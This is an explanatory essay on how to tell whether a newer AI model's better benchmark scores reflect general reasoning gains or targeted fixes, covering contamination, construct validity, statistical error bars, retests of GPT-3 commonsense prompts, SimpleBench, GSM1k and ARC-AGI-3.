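# Evaluating AI reasoning beyond single test items: how to tell general improvement from targeted fixes

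## What a benchmark score is evidence of

Researchers compare AI models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks, called items, with a scoring procedure. Developers usually publish a new model's benchmark scores beside those of older models, and readers take a higher score as evidence that the new model is better at reasoning, coding or mathematics. A higher score often does reflect such an improvement, but it can also result from training the model on the benchmark's own items, on similar items or on the test's format. Readers can't tell which of these happened from the score alone. The same uncertainty arises when a model starts to pass a single question that it used to fail.

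The best-known example is the word "strawberry". In August 2024 it became widely known that ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, counted two r's in the word. Language Log's *AIs on Rs in "strawberry"* reproduces an exchange in which the chatbot still answered two after the user had spelled the word out. Gülen (2025), in *GPT-5.2 still counts two r's in strawberry*, reported the same answer from a much later model and traced it to tokenization: a model receives text in chunks of several letters, so it does not receive the spelling directly. "Raspberry", which splits into similar chunks, produced the same wrong count. On April 28, 2026 the official ChatGPT account announced that "at long last" the chatbot got strawberry right. TechRadar (2026) reported that users then tried "cranberry" and the chatbot failed again; 9to5Google found that it repeatedly counted one r where there are three. At the same time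 as the strawberry fix, the chatbot had started to answer another familiar trick question correctly, the one about whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 meters away (drive, since the car has to be there). Some people suspected OpenAI of hardcoding both answers, or writing them into the product by hand. The cranberry failure is consistent with hardcoding but does not prove it, because several other changes would produce the same pattern.

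A change to a language model's training, its computing time or the product built around it can turn a wrong answer into a right one. A language model is a neural network that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next piece. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) divides its training into two stages. In pre-training, the network learns from a very large body of text, much of it from the internet. Post-training often uses fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples, or reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs and penalizes bad ones. Reasoning models also learn to write out intermediate steps before they answer, and they tend to do better with more computing time. The developer then builds a product around the model, adding instructions, filters and sometimes tools such as web search.

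Models that fail easy questions may still be able to reason. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) describes a well-publicized critique in which Apple researchers found that reasoning models collapsed on surprisingly simple puzzles. It contrasts this with gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad and a famous open problem that an OpenAI model solved in May 2026. Because the record is so uneven, we can learn little from one more passed question until we know why the model passed it.

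### Why a model might start to pass

The narrowest explanation for a correct answer is that the model memorized it. After August 2024, many web pages stated that "strawberry" has three r's, and a model could learn that sentence in pre-training and repeat it without counting. A hardcoded reply would have the same effect.

Suppose instead that the developer fine-tuned the model on thousands of letter-counting questions, with worked solutions that spell each word out. The model should then get cranberry right too, along with most other words, but there would be no reason to expect better answers about car washes. A model can also score higher without understanding the subject any better, because learning a test's format can earn it points on items it could already solve. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, reviewed 445 benchmarks from leading conferences and found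 that 21% of them require structured output formats, which can themselves be difficult for models.

An added instruction to spell words out before counting, a tool that runs code, or more computing time may correct an answer without changing the underlying model. A pass that follows a failure may also be luck, since the same model can give different answers to the same question on different attempts. *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (Song, Han and Goodman, 2026) separates tasks on which a model fails outright from tasks on which its apparent success is unstable.

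The broadest explanation is that the model has become better at working through problems step by step, which helps it count letters and do many other tasks. This would be a general gain, meaning an improvement that carries over to related tasks the developer did not prepare for. A targeted fix is a change in training or setup that raises scores on particular items, item types or formats without a matching gain on related tasks.

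These two terms name the ends of a range. Letter counting is a narrow class of problems, spelling tasks are a wider class, and arithmetic is so wide that nobody objects when a developer trains on it. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) report a gain that falls between the two ends. They fine-tuned Olmo 3, a small model whose developers publish its training data, on copies or close variants of half the items in MuSR, a benchmark of multistep reasoning about short stories. Accuracy on the held-out half rose from 66% to about 87%, as high as on the half they had used, so memorized answers cannot explain the gain. Yet accuracy on TrueDetective, a separate set of detective puzzles, stayed near 28%. They use the term "shallow generalization" for a gain that extends to new items from the same benchmark but no further. The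 TrueDetective result is weak evidence, as they acknowledge. Guessing alone would score about 24%, so the puzzles may have been too hard for this model to show any improvement.

The outcome was different with programming problems. Spiesberger and colleagues fine-tuned the same model on variants of half the items in MBPP, a collection of short Python exercises. Accuracy rose by 7 points on the other half, and from 55% to 67% on HumanEval, a separate Python benchmark. Training on verbatim copies added 17 points on the practiced half, 2 on the other half and nothing on HumanEval. The variants targeted MBPP as directly as the copies did, but the model learned something about writing Python from them that should also help programmers who use it.

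Spiesberger and colleagues raise an objection to their own inquiry. A developer may reasonably try to include every common task in the training data, and the resulting model would be useful even if each of its gains were shallow. They accept this, but add that a model that is good at filling the gaps between known problems may still do worse on unfamiliar ones. The objection seems right for users whose work resembles the training data. It is much less relevant to people who want to forecast how a model will handle a problem that nobody has yet posed, and people regularly use benchmark scores as evidence for such forecasts.

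### Contamination

Contamination is the presence of test items, or close copies of them, in a model's training data. It seldom requires an intent to cheat. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) describes several ways it can happen, including a web crawler collecting the benchmark's own files, a blog post or teacher's handout reproducing the problems with solutions, a fine-tuning set containing questions modeled on the benchmark, and someone deliberately adding test items to climb a leaderboard. Bean and colleagues describe a slower process with a similar effect. When many teams spend years trying to raise scores on one benchmark, the techniques that survive are the ones that suit that benchmark, whether or not any test items enter the training data.

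How closely a training item must match a test item to count as contamination depends on the definition. *When Benchmarks Leak* (2026) includes even training items from the same distribution as the test, such as the other half of a randomly split benchmark. By this definition, the MuSR experiment contaminated both halves.

Developers try to remove test items by searching for matching text. For *K2-Horizon* (2026), a family of open models, developers scanned their training data against 208 benchmarks for shared sequences of eight words or word pieces. They found matches in at most 0.026% of the documents in any category of data, and removed the matching documents for the 18 benchmarks on which they report results. They acknowledge that this search misses paraphrased or translated items. To measure how much such searches miss, Spiesberger and colleagues collected pairs of training documents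 and test items that pose the same underlying problem in different words, then applied the filters that several developers have published. No single filter removed more than 6.5% of the pairs. Olmo 3's training data contained at least one such near-duplicate for every MBPP item and for 76% of the items in a benchmark of CodeForces programming-contest problems. It also contained verbatim copies of about half the test items in ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles. The Olmo team has since corrected this error.

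*LeakScale* (Singh, 2026) leaked test items on purpose to measure how much they raise a model's score, which cannot be learned just by finding a leak. Each of 2,048 programming tasks offered four choices, and the right one depended on an arbitrary fact that the task did not state, so a model without the fact could only guess. Singh fine-tuned two versions of each model, supplied each version with the facts for a different half of the tasks, and compared the two versions task by task. Exposure added between 3.2 and 10.7 points to a baseline of about 25%, depending on the model and the programming language, although each version had seen its facts equally often. The gains were almost as large when the tasks were paraphrased. These figures do not carry over to ordinary benchmarks, because an able model might have solved a leaked item there by reasoning.

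*On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) comes closer to the ordinary case. One copy of a small open model, fine-tuned on 15,000 clean examples, averaged 42.5% across six science and mathematics benchmarks. Another copy, whose fine-tuning data included every benchmark item three times, averaged 53.3%. Both copies scored 77.5% on one of the six, a school mathematics competition. A third copy, fine-tuned on 1.2 million clean examples, averaged 61.2%. A reader who saw only the averages of 53.3% and 61.2% could not tell which copy had been trained on the test items.

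### Scores that are too high and scores that are too low

A benchmark free of contamination can still mislead if its items require something other than the ability it is meant to measure. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what its makers claim it measures. The idea comes from psychology, where nobody can observe a trait like intelligence directly. Bean and colleagues use the example of GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems meant to measure multistep mathematical reasoning. Its items also require reading comprehension and accurate arithmetic, so a model that only gets better at multiplication will score higher. Only about half of the benchmarks they reviewed came with any evidence of construct validity.

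One way to gather such evidence is to compare scores across tests. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) explains that scores on two mathematics benchmarks should agree more closely with each other than with scores on a history trivia test. If all three rise and fall together, the mathematics benchmarks may be measuring a general ability to do well on tests, and their makers will struggle to justify calling them measures of mathematical ability.

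SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems, shows how one benchmark can both overstate and understate a model's ability. A model passes an item if its code change satisfies a set of hidden tests. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains why the company stopped reporting the score. OpenAI probed three models from different developers, and each could reproduce the original human-written fix or exact details of the problem statement for some items, which pushes scores up. It also had engineers audit 138 items that one of its earlier models did not consistently solve. They found material flaws in 59.4% of these, which pushes scores down on about 82 of the 500 items. In one item, the hidden tests require a function name that the problem description never mentions, so a correct solution that uses any other name fails.

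The two errors also compound each other. A model that has seen the original fix can supply the unmentioned name, so exposure helps most on items with unfair tests. GPT-5.2 solved 31 items that OpenAI considered nearly impossible, and in at least one of them its written reasoning drew on the software's later release notes. The best score on the benchmark had risen from 74.9% to 80.9% in the preceding six months, and it is hard to say how much of that rise came from improved skill.

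Low scores have more ordinary causes too. Bengio and colleagues note that results depend heavily on the wording of the prompt and the choice of test examples, and that reasoning models improve when they have more computing power. A failed item therefore shows only that the model failed under one setup. A better setup may reveal an ability the model already had, in which case the higher score reflects better testing.

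### How much of a difference is chance

Even with valid, uncontaminated items, a score is an estimate. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the items of a benchmark as a random draw from a much larger population of similar questions. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a 2026 publication of the US standards agency, makes the same distinction explicit: benchmark accuracy is performance on the fixed items, and generalized accuracy is performance on the wider population. Most readers care about the wider population. If a model answers a proportion *p* of *n* independent items correctly, the standard error of that estimate is

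√( *p*(1 − *p*) / *n* )

A score of 80% on 100 items has a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2 / 100) = 0.04, or 4 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors either way, from 72% to 88%.

Suppose the next model scores 85% on the same test. Its standard error is about 3.6 points, and the standard error of the difference is the square root of the sum of the two squared errors, about 5.4 points. The interval for the five-point gain is roughly −5.5 to +15.5, so the gain may be noise. With around 440 items, the same gain would just be statistically significant at the usual threshold. Miller recommends comparing the two models item by item, which removes some of the noise because both tend to get the same items wrong. If their scores have a correlation of 0.5, the standard error falls to 3.8 points, and the interval still includes zero.

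The formula assumes independent items, and many benchmarks violate that assumption. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about only 588 passages. When Miller allowed for the shared passages, the standard error tripled, from 0.44 to 1.34 points. The formula also fails on very short tests. A model that answers all 15 questions of a mathematics competition correctly gets a standard error of zero, as if its score had no uncertainty. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) documents this problem on real results. Even large tests do not settle every ranking. Chandrahas (2026), in *evalci*, reanalyzed published scores for nine models from 2024 and earlier on a test of 14,042 questions. Three of the eight gaps between adjacent models, each 1.3 points or less, were not statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons, though item-by-item data might have shown that some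 of them were. Bean and colleagues found statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty in only 16% of the benchmarks they reviewed.

Adding items to a benchmark reduces sampling error but does not correct for contamination. If a model has trained on a benchmark's 10,000 items, its score is a precise but misleading estimate of its ability, because those items no longer represent similar questions it has not seen.

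### What a general gain predicts

The competing explanations for a higher score imply different results on other tasks. Memorizing the answer for "strawberry" doesn't improve performance on "cranberry". Training on letter counting fixes both but does little for the car wash question. Spiesberger and colleagues recommend that evaluators report a control benchmark from the same field beside every target benchmark, chosen so that the model already scores well above chance on it and has room to improve. It is hard to find a control that the developer has not also trained on, since most developers, according to Bengio and colleagues, neither track nor disclose contamination. Where evaluators can find one, they can test whether the gain is general, because a general gain should also appear on related tasks that nobody prepared the model for.

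## Asking a failed question again

The simplest way to check for progress is to ask a newer model a question that an older one failed. Critics and defenders of GPT-3, a language model OpenAI released in 2020, did this repeatedly over the next two years. Their dispute was one of the first public arguments over whether a developer had improved a model generally or only fixed its known mistakes.

### The tests of 2020

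In January 2020 the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus published a list of easy prompts that GPT-2 got wrong. After the release of its successor, GPT-3, he and Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, looked for similar failures. These models continued whatever text they received, so most of the tests were unfinished stories. *Experiments testing GPT-3's ability at commonsense reasoning* (Marcus and Davis, 2020) lists 157 tests from August 2020, which they counted as 71 successes, 70 failures and 16 flawed answers.

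In one story, a thirsty person with a bad cold drinks cranberry juice that contains a teaspoon of grape juice. GPT-3 continued the story with "You are now dead." In another, a dining table is too wide for the doorway to the living room. In GPT-3's continuation, the door is removed and cut in half with a table saw, which would not widen the doorway. When rain had soaked a sack of flour, GPT-3's solution was to dry the flour out. It did better when a sparrow had built a nest on the sack. In that continuation, the baker would have to wait for the eggs to hatch.

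Marcus and Davis called their totals "essentially meaningless". They had written the prompts to be difficult and tried them first on AI Dungeon, a text game that ran on a version of GPT-3. They dropped every prompt that the game continued reasonably and kept no record of how many they dropped. The 45% success rate therefore describes only the prompts they kept. Marcus and Davis asked other researchers not to use the collection to measure progress.

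Their list also shows how much a single failure can depend on luck. A setting called temperature controls how often a model picks something other than the most probable next piece of text. Marcus and Davis tried nearly every prompt both at temperature zero and with some randomness. At temperature zero, GPT-3 suggested sawing the door. With randomness, it suggested taking the table apart, which they counted as a success. Given a story about stirring lemonade with a cigarette, it wrote a sensible ending at temperature zero, but with randomness it digressed about the founding of the Cremation Association of North America. Critics and defenders later cited both prompts as questions that GPT-3 had failed, although it had passed each on one of two attempts.

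### Were people correcting the answers?

The economist Gary Smith repeated both prompts in March 2022, along with questions of his own that GPT-3 had answered badly in January. In Mind Matters' *The AI Illusion*, he reported that the answers had become sensible. In January he had asked four times whether it is safe to walk downstairs backwards with closed eyes. The answers contradicted each other, and one reply was a question about whether he had a TV. In March he asked twice and got a clear no both times.

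Smith then wrote new questions, found new failures and saw the answers change overnight. On March 18, GPT-3 answered that it depended on the situation whether to start a campfire with a match or a bat. On March 19, it recommended the match. Smith concluded that people were probably writing the better answers by hand. OpenAI had disclosed that about 40 contractors labeled the data on which it fine-tuned InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions, and Smith inferred that they were also correcting answers to users' questions. As confirmation, he cited GPT-3's response to a slightly changed question on March 19. When he asked whether a box or a match was better for starting a fire, it replied that there was no definitive answer.

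Changing the question was a good idea, because a handwritten answer about matches and bats would not help with boxes. But a single failure on the changed question is weak evidence, because GPT-3's answers varied between attempts. One person who resubmitted the campfire question several times got both "A match" and a reply that either would do. Smith had no evidence that any contractor had seen his questions, or that a person had written any of the new answers. An OpenAI spokesperson told the reporter Katyanna Quach that the company did not hire copywriters to edit generated answers, and Smith then said he had been mistaken. The statistician Andrew Gelman, who had at first presented Smith's account as correct, changed his headline, called his post misleading, and suggested that an unannounced update or the program's many settings might explain what Smith saw.

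Luck does not easily explain the overnight change, since all seven of the answers that Smith printed for both days had improved. A model update would explain it without anyone having written answers to those questions by hand. The fine-tuning that OpenAI disclosed may also account for some of the improvement since January. Examples from contractors can teach a model to treat a prompt as a request for a useful answer, which would improve its replies to many questions that no contractor had seen.

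### Repeating only the failures

The blogger Scott Alexander also repeated Marcus's questions, but drew the opposite conclusion from the improvement. In Astral Codex Ten's *My Bet*, he described a cycle in which critics name trivial tasks that supposedly require true intelligence, a larger model performs them, and the critics find slightly harder ones. He gave an advanced version of GPT-3 nine of the prompts that GPT-2 had failed, and judged between five and seven of the answers right, depending on how strict one is. He also tried a conceptually similar example of his own for each prompt, to check that OpenAI had not added Marcus's examples by hand, and reported that OpenAI had not. This was a better check than repeating the questions alone, but he did not print the new examples or the answers, so readers could not judge how closely the examples resembled the originals.

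Alexander then tried six prompts that the original GPT-3 had failed and gave the newer version 4.5 out of 6. The half point was for a story about a lawyer with stained suit pants and a clean, stylish bathing suit. The newer model's output still had the lawyer wear the bathing suit to court, but included a remark that this was not normal court attire. Alexander concluded that Marcus's examples had not identified a lasting limit, because the next model usually got them right. He did not argue that GPT-3 had humanlike intelligence, and compared it to ELIZA, an early chatbot that would reply "Hello" to a greeting in the middle of a long conversation. An ELIZA 2.0 could stop making this mistake, even without a handwritten correction, and still be nothing like a human mind.

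Marcus and Davis replied that Alexander had biased his test by using only prompts that GPT-3 had failed, so he could detect improvement but not deterioration. Random variation makes this problem worse. Suppose a model answers each of 100 questions correctly half the time. It will fail about 50 on the first attempt, and if a tester repeats only those, it will pass about 25, even though it has not changed.

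Davis and Marcus (2022), in *Experiments in Commonsense Reasoning in GPT-3*, reran the whole collection in June 2022, trying each of 80 prompts once. They counted 40 successes, 32 failures and 8 flawed answers, which raised the success rate from 45% to 50%. GPT-3 now recommended buying new flour to replace the soaked flour. But it got a question about frogs wrong that it had answered correctly in 2020. Six frogs were on a log, two left and three joined, and GPT-3 now answered five instead of seven. A new model that is better on average may still fail questions that its predecessor answered correctly.

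The rerun is too small to show how much GPT-3 had improved. If we treat every test as independent, the five-point gain has a 95% confidence interval of roughly −9 to +18 points. The real uncertainty may be larger, because the 2020 tests were mostly pairs of attempts at the same prompts. The scoring was also strict. Davis and Marcus failed one answer about eating soup without a spoon only because it suggested asking the waiter for a fork if no spoons were available. They did acknowledge that the 2022 version was much less likely to give bizarre answers or wander off the subject, an improvement their totals barely reflect.

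The retests are evidence against stored answers. GPT-3 produced three different solutions for the table that would not fit through the doorway: serving dinner in the dining room (Smith), removing the table's legs (Alexander), and turning the table sideways (Davis and Marcus). A single handwritten reply would not vary like this, but training on several versions of the story could still have produced all three.

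### What people answered

Some of the failures may not have been failures of reasoning. *Humans vs. Gary Marcus vs. Slate Star Codex* describes a test in which Surge AI, a company that evaluates language models for their developers, gave five of the disputed prompts to people. Of 15 people who continued the story about the lawyer, six chose the bathing suit and seven chose some pair of pants. Three prompts had the form "I grew up in Trenton. I speak fluent", with Mykonos and Hamburg as the other places. A third of the answers named something other than the obvious language, including Dothraki, from *Game of Thrones*. In another prompt, the narrator left some keys in a pub and went home, and people had to complete the sentence "My keys are now". Half of them said the keys were somewhere other than the pub.

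Surge AI went too far in declaring GPT-3 the winner on all of these prompts. The people who answered them were probably trying to be entertaining, and their jokes are not evidence of whether GPT-3 could have worked out the expected answers. The jokes do show that the prompts had poor construct validity, since a person with good common sense could fail them. Surge AI did not test the grape juice or sawn door prompts, where GPT-3's mistakes are harder to excuse.

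The ambiguity also makes a later pass harder to interpret. GPT-3 continued the Trenton sentence with Spanish but gave English when Alexander reworded it to be about someone's first language, so the model already had the knowledge. A newer model could pass the original prompt by treating it as a test question, without reasoning any better about where people live and what they speak.

### What a new question is worth

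A short calculation shows why Alexander's extra examples mattered more than his repeats. Suppose that a model passes a question it used to fail, and that the only possible explanations are a general gain and a targeted fix. To use invented probabilities, a general gain makes a pass on the old question 90% likely, and a fix makes it 99% likely. The pass then multiplies the odds of a general gain by 0.9/0.99, or about 0.91. Because a pass is likely under both explanations, it is almost no help in choosing between them, though it slightly favors the fix.

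Now suppose that the tester writes five sibling questions, which are new questions that require the same ability. A general gain gives the model a 0.9 chance of passing each one, and a fix gives it a 0.3 chance. Each success triples the odds of a general gain, so five successes multiply them by

(0.9 / 0.3)⁵ = 3⁵ = 243

A reader who first thought a fix nine times as likely as a general gain would, after five successes, favor the general gain by 27 to 1. A failure shifts the odds more than a success does. Its probability is 0.1 after a general gain and 0.7 after a fix, so it divides the odds by seven. With four successes and one failure, the factor falls from 243 to about 12. With three successes and two failures, it is about 0.55, which slightly favors the fix.

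We can multiply the ratios like this only if the siblings are independent, meaning that under either explanation a pass on one does not make a pass on another more likely. Sibling questions are seldom independent, because a fix that covers one often covers the rest, as training on letter counting would. In the extreme case, where a model always passes or fails all five siblings together, five passes are no stronger evidence than one, and the factor is 3.

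Even a small chance of a broad fix makes this evidence much weaker. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the developer's fix covered the whole type of question, so that the model passes each sibling with probability 0.9. Otherwise it passes each with probability 0.23, which keeps the average at 0.3. The probability of five successes is now about 0.06 after a fix and 0.59 after a general gain, so the factor is about 10 instead of 243. More siblings of the same type cannot raise it above 10, because the model is as likely to pass them after a fix that covers the whole type as after a general gain. A tester who wants stronger evidence needs siblings that differ in more than surface details.

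Several other prompts in the GPT-3 collection are siblings of the table story, because they also ask whether one object fits into another. In the 2022 rerun, GPT-3 proposed a larger box for a china plate and another storage place for a jigsaw puzzle too wide for its drawer. It failed on a piece of fabric that would have fit into a small box, and gave a flawed answer about a plate that did fit. With the invented probabilities, two successes and one failure multiply the odds by 9/7, so they barely change. Counting the flawed answer as a second failure would favor a fix. These prompts had also been public since 2020, so OpenAI could have trained on them as easily as on the table story.

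### SimpleBench

SimpleBench also uses easy questions to expose models' weaknesses, but it has many more of them. It consists of trick questions and questions about space, time and social situations, and for a long time people with a high-school education did better on it than any model. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reports in *SimpleBench* that the benchmark has 213 questions, each with six possible answers. Each model attempts every question five times and is scored on its average accuracy. Averaging largely removes the luck of a single attempt, which made the GPT-3 retests so hard to interpret.

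On SimpleBench's November 2025 leaderboard, GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, scored 17.8%, barely above the 16.7% expected from guessing. The SimpleBench team suggested that OpenAI had optimized the model for uses such as mathematics and coding at the expense of broader reasoning, which would make its low score a side effect of targeted training. On the same leaderboard, o1-preview, one of the first reasoning models, scored 41.7%, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro led with 76.4%. According to Doroshenko, Anthropic's Claude Fable took the lead in June 2026 with 81.9%, just below the human average of 83.7%.

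Models passed that average within three months. Tabbit's *SimpleBench* (2026) records scores of 86.6% for Claude Fable 5.1 and 86.5% for GPT-6 Astra Pro on the September 8 leaderboard. By November the SimpleBench team had crossed out the statement on its website that people outperformed every model it had tested.

The human average comes from only nine people, who each answered 25 questions. If we treat their 225 answers as independent, the average has a standard error of about 2.5 points, and differences between the nine people could make the true uncertainty larger. Claude Fable 5.1's lead of 2.9 points has a 95% confidence interval of roughly −4 to +10, so the safest reading is that the best models now do about as well as these people did. The models also received a hint, an instruction in the standard prompt to pick "the most realistic answer".

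The rise from near-guessing to 86.6% is much larger than the uncertainty in either score. It is stronger evidence of improvement than repeating any number of GPT-3 prompts, because a developer could not produce it by correcting a few famous answers. A broader targeted fix could still explain it, since trick questions are a recognizable type, a developer can train on thousands of them, and each new model gets the same SimpleBench questions.

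## New questions the model cannot have seen

A developer cannot train a model on a question that nobody has written yet, so evaluators can check a public benchmark score by writing new items to the same specification. They match the new items to the public ones in difficulty, then give both sets to the same model under the same conditions. If the model does much worse on the new items, part of its public score came from something that does not help with similar problems.

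To measure an improvement in this way, evaluators test an older and a newer model on both sets. The part of the improvement that did not carry over is

(gain on public items) − (gain on new items)

Suppose an older model scores 70% on the public items and 68% on the new ones, and a newer model scores 90% and 75%. The gains are 20 and 7 points, so 13 of the 20 points did not carry over to the new items. The newer model's two scores differ by 15 points, but the older model also did 2 points worse on the new items, perhaps because they are slightly harder. Comparing gains removes that 2-point difference. But if the older model had already trained on the public items, its gap was partly due to contamination, and the 13-point figure understates how much contamination raised the newer model's public score.

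The calculation combines four scores, so it needs many items. With 100 items in each set, the 13-point estimate has a standard error of about 8.4 points, so its 95% confidence interval includes zero. With 1,000 items in each, the interval runs from about 8 to 18 points.

### A second set of grade-school problems

*A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) introduces GSM1k, a new version of GSM8K, the set of grade-school word problems. Annotators at Scale AI, a data company, saw three GSM8K problems that take a given number of steps to solve, then wrote a new problem with the same number of steps. They were not allowed to use language models. Other annotators solved each new problem without seeing the intended answer, and Zhang and colleagues discarded it if the two answers differed. Of the 2,108 problems, 1,419 remained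 after this check. A final audit and some trimming to match the size of the answers to those in GSM8K left 1,205.

When 19 annotators tried to pick the one new problem out of a group of five, they succeeded 21.8% of the time, barely above the 20% expected from guessing. Another 14 annotators solved an average of 4.36 new problems and 4.07 old ones in 15 minutes. Zhang and colleagues also tested two models whose training data predates GSM8K and found almost no difference between their scores on the old and new problems. This last check is weaker than it sounds because one of the models, GPT-2, solved less than 1% of either set and could hardly have done worse on the new one.

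Among some 60 models from 2024 and earlier, the largest drop was 8 points, for Yi-6B-Chat, a small open model that solved 43.7% of the old problems and 35.7% of the new ones. Nearly all of Microsoft's Phi models and Mistral's models also did worse on GSM1k. The strongest models scored about the same on both sets. GPT-4o went from 93.1% to 92.9%, and Claude 3 Opus did 2.2 points better on the new problems.

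Either the developers of the strongest models kept GSM8K out of their training data more carefully, or these models could solve the new problems whether or not they had seen the old ones. Zhang and colleagues lean toward the second explanation because Mistral's largest model was the only one in its family whose score did not drop, and Mistral is unlikely to have cleaned the data for that model alone. A strong model also has less to gain from memorization, since one that can work out 93% of the answers can add at most 7 points by remembering the rest.

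A drop on new problems can have causes other than leaked test items. Zhang and colleagues estimated how familiar each model was with the text of GSM8K, using the probability the model gave to that text, and found only a moderate correlation with the size of the drop. One model had one of the largest drops, 7.2 points, but did not seem especially familiar with the text. Zhang and colleagues suggest that developers may also have trained on similar problems, or chosen the final version of a model by its GSM8K score. Even the models with large drops could still reason to some extent. Phi-2, for example, lost 6 points but still solved half of the new problems.

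The published scores also show how much models improved from one generation to the next. Between Llama 2 and Llama 3, two generations of Meta's open models, the 70-billion-parameter version gained 26.5 points on GSM8K and 26.2 on GSM1k, so almost the whole gain carried over to the new problems. The smallest version gained 36.1 and 33.2 points. The difference of 2.9 points is within the sampling error, but it doesn't include the gap that already existed in Llama 2, whose smallest version scored 2.5 points lower on GSM1k than on GSM8K.

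A single model's drop can depend on the prompt. When Zhang and colleagues used a different set of worked examples and another answer format, the drop for Llama 3 8B Instruct shrank from 6.2 points to 2.3, and a mathematics model from DeepSeek went from doing 3.1 points better on the new problems to doing 6.4 points worse. The pattern across model families was more stable.

Leading models already scored above 95% on GSM8K by June 2024, so neither it nor the new set is much use for evaluating their successors. Writing and checking the new problems cost about $180,000. Changing the names and numbers in existing problems, as GSM-Symbolic does, is cheaper, but those variants cover a much narrower range.

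### Games without instructions

Zhang and colleagues made their new problems as similar to the public ones as they could. In *ARC-AGI-3*, the ARC Prize Foundation (2026) argues that hidden items should differ from the public ones. The foundation's earlier benchmarks, ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, consist of puzzles in which the solver infers a rule from a few pairs of colored grids. Official scores came from hidden puzzles, but a developer could have a model generate and solve millions of similar puzzles, check the solutions automatically, and train the model on the correct ones. The model would then have been trained on puzzles close to almost any hidden one.

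The foundation believes something like this happened, whether or not developers intended it. When given grids of plain numbers, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta in its reasoning. ARC puzzles use those colors for those numbers, but the prompt mentioned neither the colors nor the benchmark. The model's training data very probably included ARC data, though we can't tell from this how much that raised its score.

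ARC-AGI-3 launched in March 2026 and consists of small games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 colored cells, can press a few keys or select a cell, and gets no instructions or stated goal. There are 25 public games and two hidden sets of 55, one for testing commercial models and one for a contest. The hidden games are harder than the public ones and mostly work differently, so a lower score on them, unlike a lower score on GSM1k, is not a sign of contamination. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, by Zeng, Wang and colleagues, reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the hidden ones.

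Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept only games that at least two of them completed. Its statement that humans can solve 100% of the games therefore doesn't mean that a typical person can. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) puts the average tester's score at about 48%.

The score for a completed level depends on how many actions the model took:

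(human actions / model's actions)²

The human figure is roughly the median number of actions among people who completed the level. A model that takes twice as many actions scores 25%, and one that takes ten times as many would score 1%. Scores are capped for models that beat the human figure. Later levels carry more weight, and thinking time does not affect the score. The foundation stops a model once it has taken five times the human number of actions. A model that finished every level just within this limit would score about 4%. Scores at launch ranged from 0.1% to 0.5%, so the models must have left most levels unfinished.

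The next models from OpenAI and Anthropic also stayed below 1%, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. Scores then rose quickly. The table gives results on the hidden games, using either ARC Prize's standard setup or setups adapted to a developer's own models. Most of the results come from ARC Prize, including its *Results* page. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) reported the November scores on the standard setup in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* and *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*. ARC Prize lists Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.7% without naming the setup, which was probably adapted.

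| Model | Month (2026) | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 0.5% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.2% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 79% | probably 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |

### Why the setup matters so much

The setup is the software that shows the model each grid and passes on its next move. On the standard setup, a model loses its private reasoning after every move and keeps only the notes it writes. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the adapted setup preserves the model's reasoning and condenses it when the conversation gets long. OpenAI also offers these general memory features to its customers for other work.

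The 37-point gap between GPT-6 Astra's two scores measures how much worse the model plays when it has to rely on its notes. The results at different levels of reasoning effort fit this explanation. On the standard setup, Astra scored 17.5% at low effort but 35.2% with reasoning turned off, possibly because it then did its thinking in the visible reply, which this setup keeps. On the adapted setup, it scored at least 96.7% at every level. Contamination can't explain the gap, because the same model played the same games on both setups.

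Neither score is the model's true ability. The adapted setup is the better guide to what Astra can do in practice, since customers can use the same features. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reported that ARC Prize defended its standard setup as the fairer way to compare developers because every model gets the same interface. But the same interface can suit one developer's models better than another's. Claude Fable 5.2 leads GPT-6.2 Astra by almost 9 points on the standard setup and probably trails it slightly on the adapted one. With only 55 games, even the larger gap could be due to chance.

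To measure progress, we have to compare scores from the same setup. The rise from GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% to GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% came from both a better model and a better memory. On the standard setup, the rise was 55 points, which is still very large for two months.

### What success on unseen games could mean

None of these models could have memorized solutions to the hidden games, unless the games leaked. Their developers could still have trained them on many similar games. The foundation calls this domain-specific overfitting and tries to keep specially prepared systems off its official leaderboard, but it cannot inspect what developers train on.

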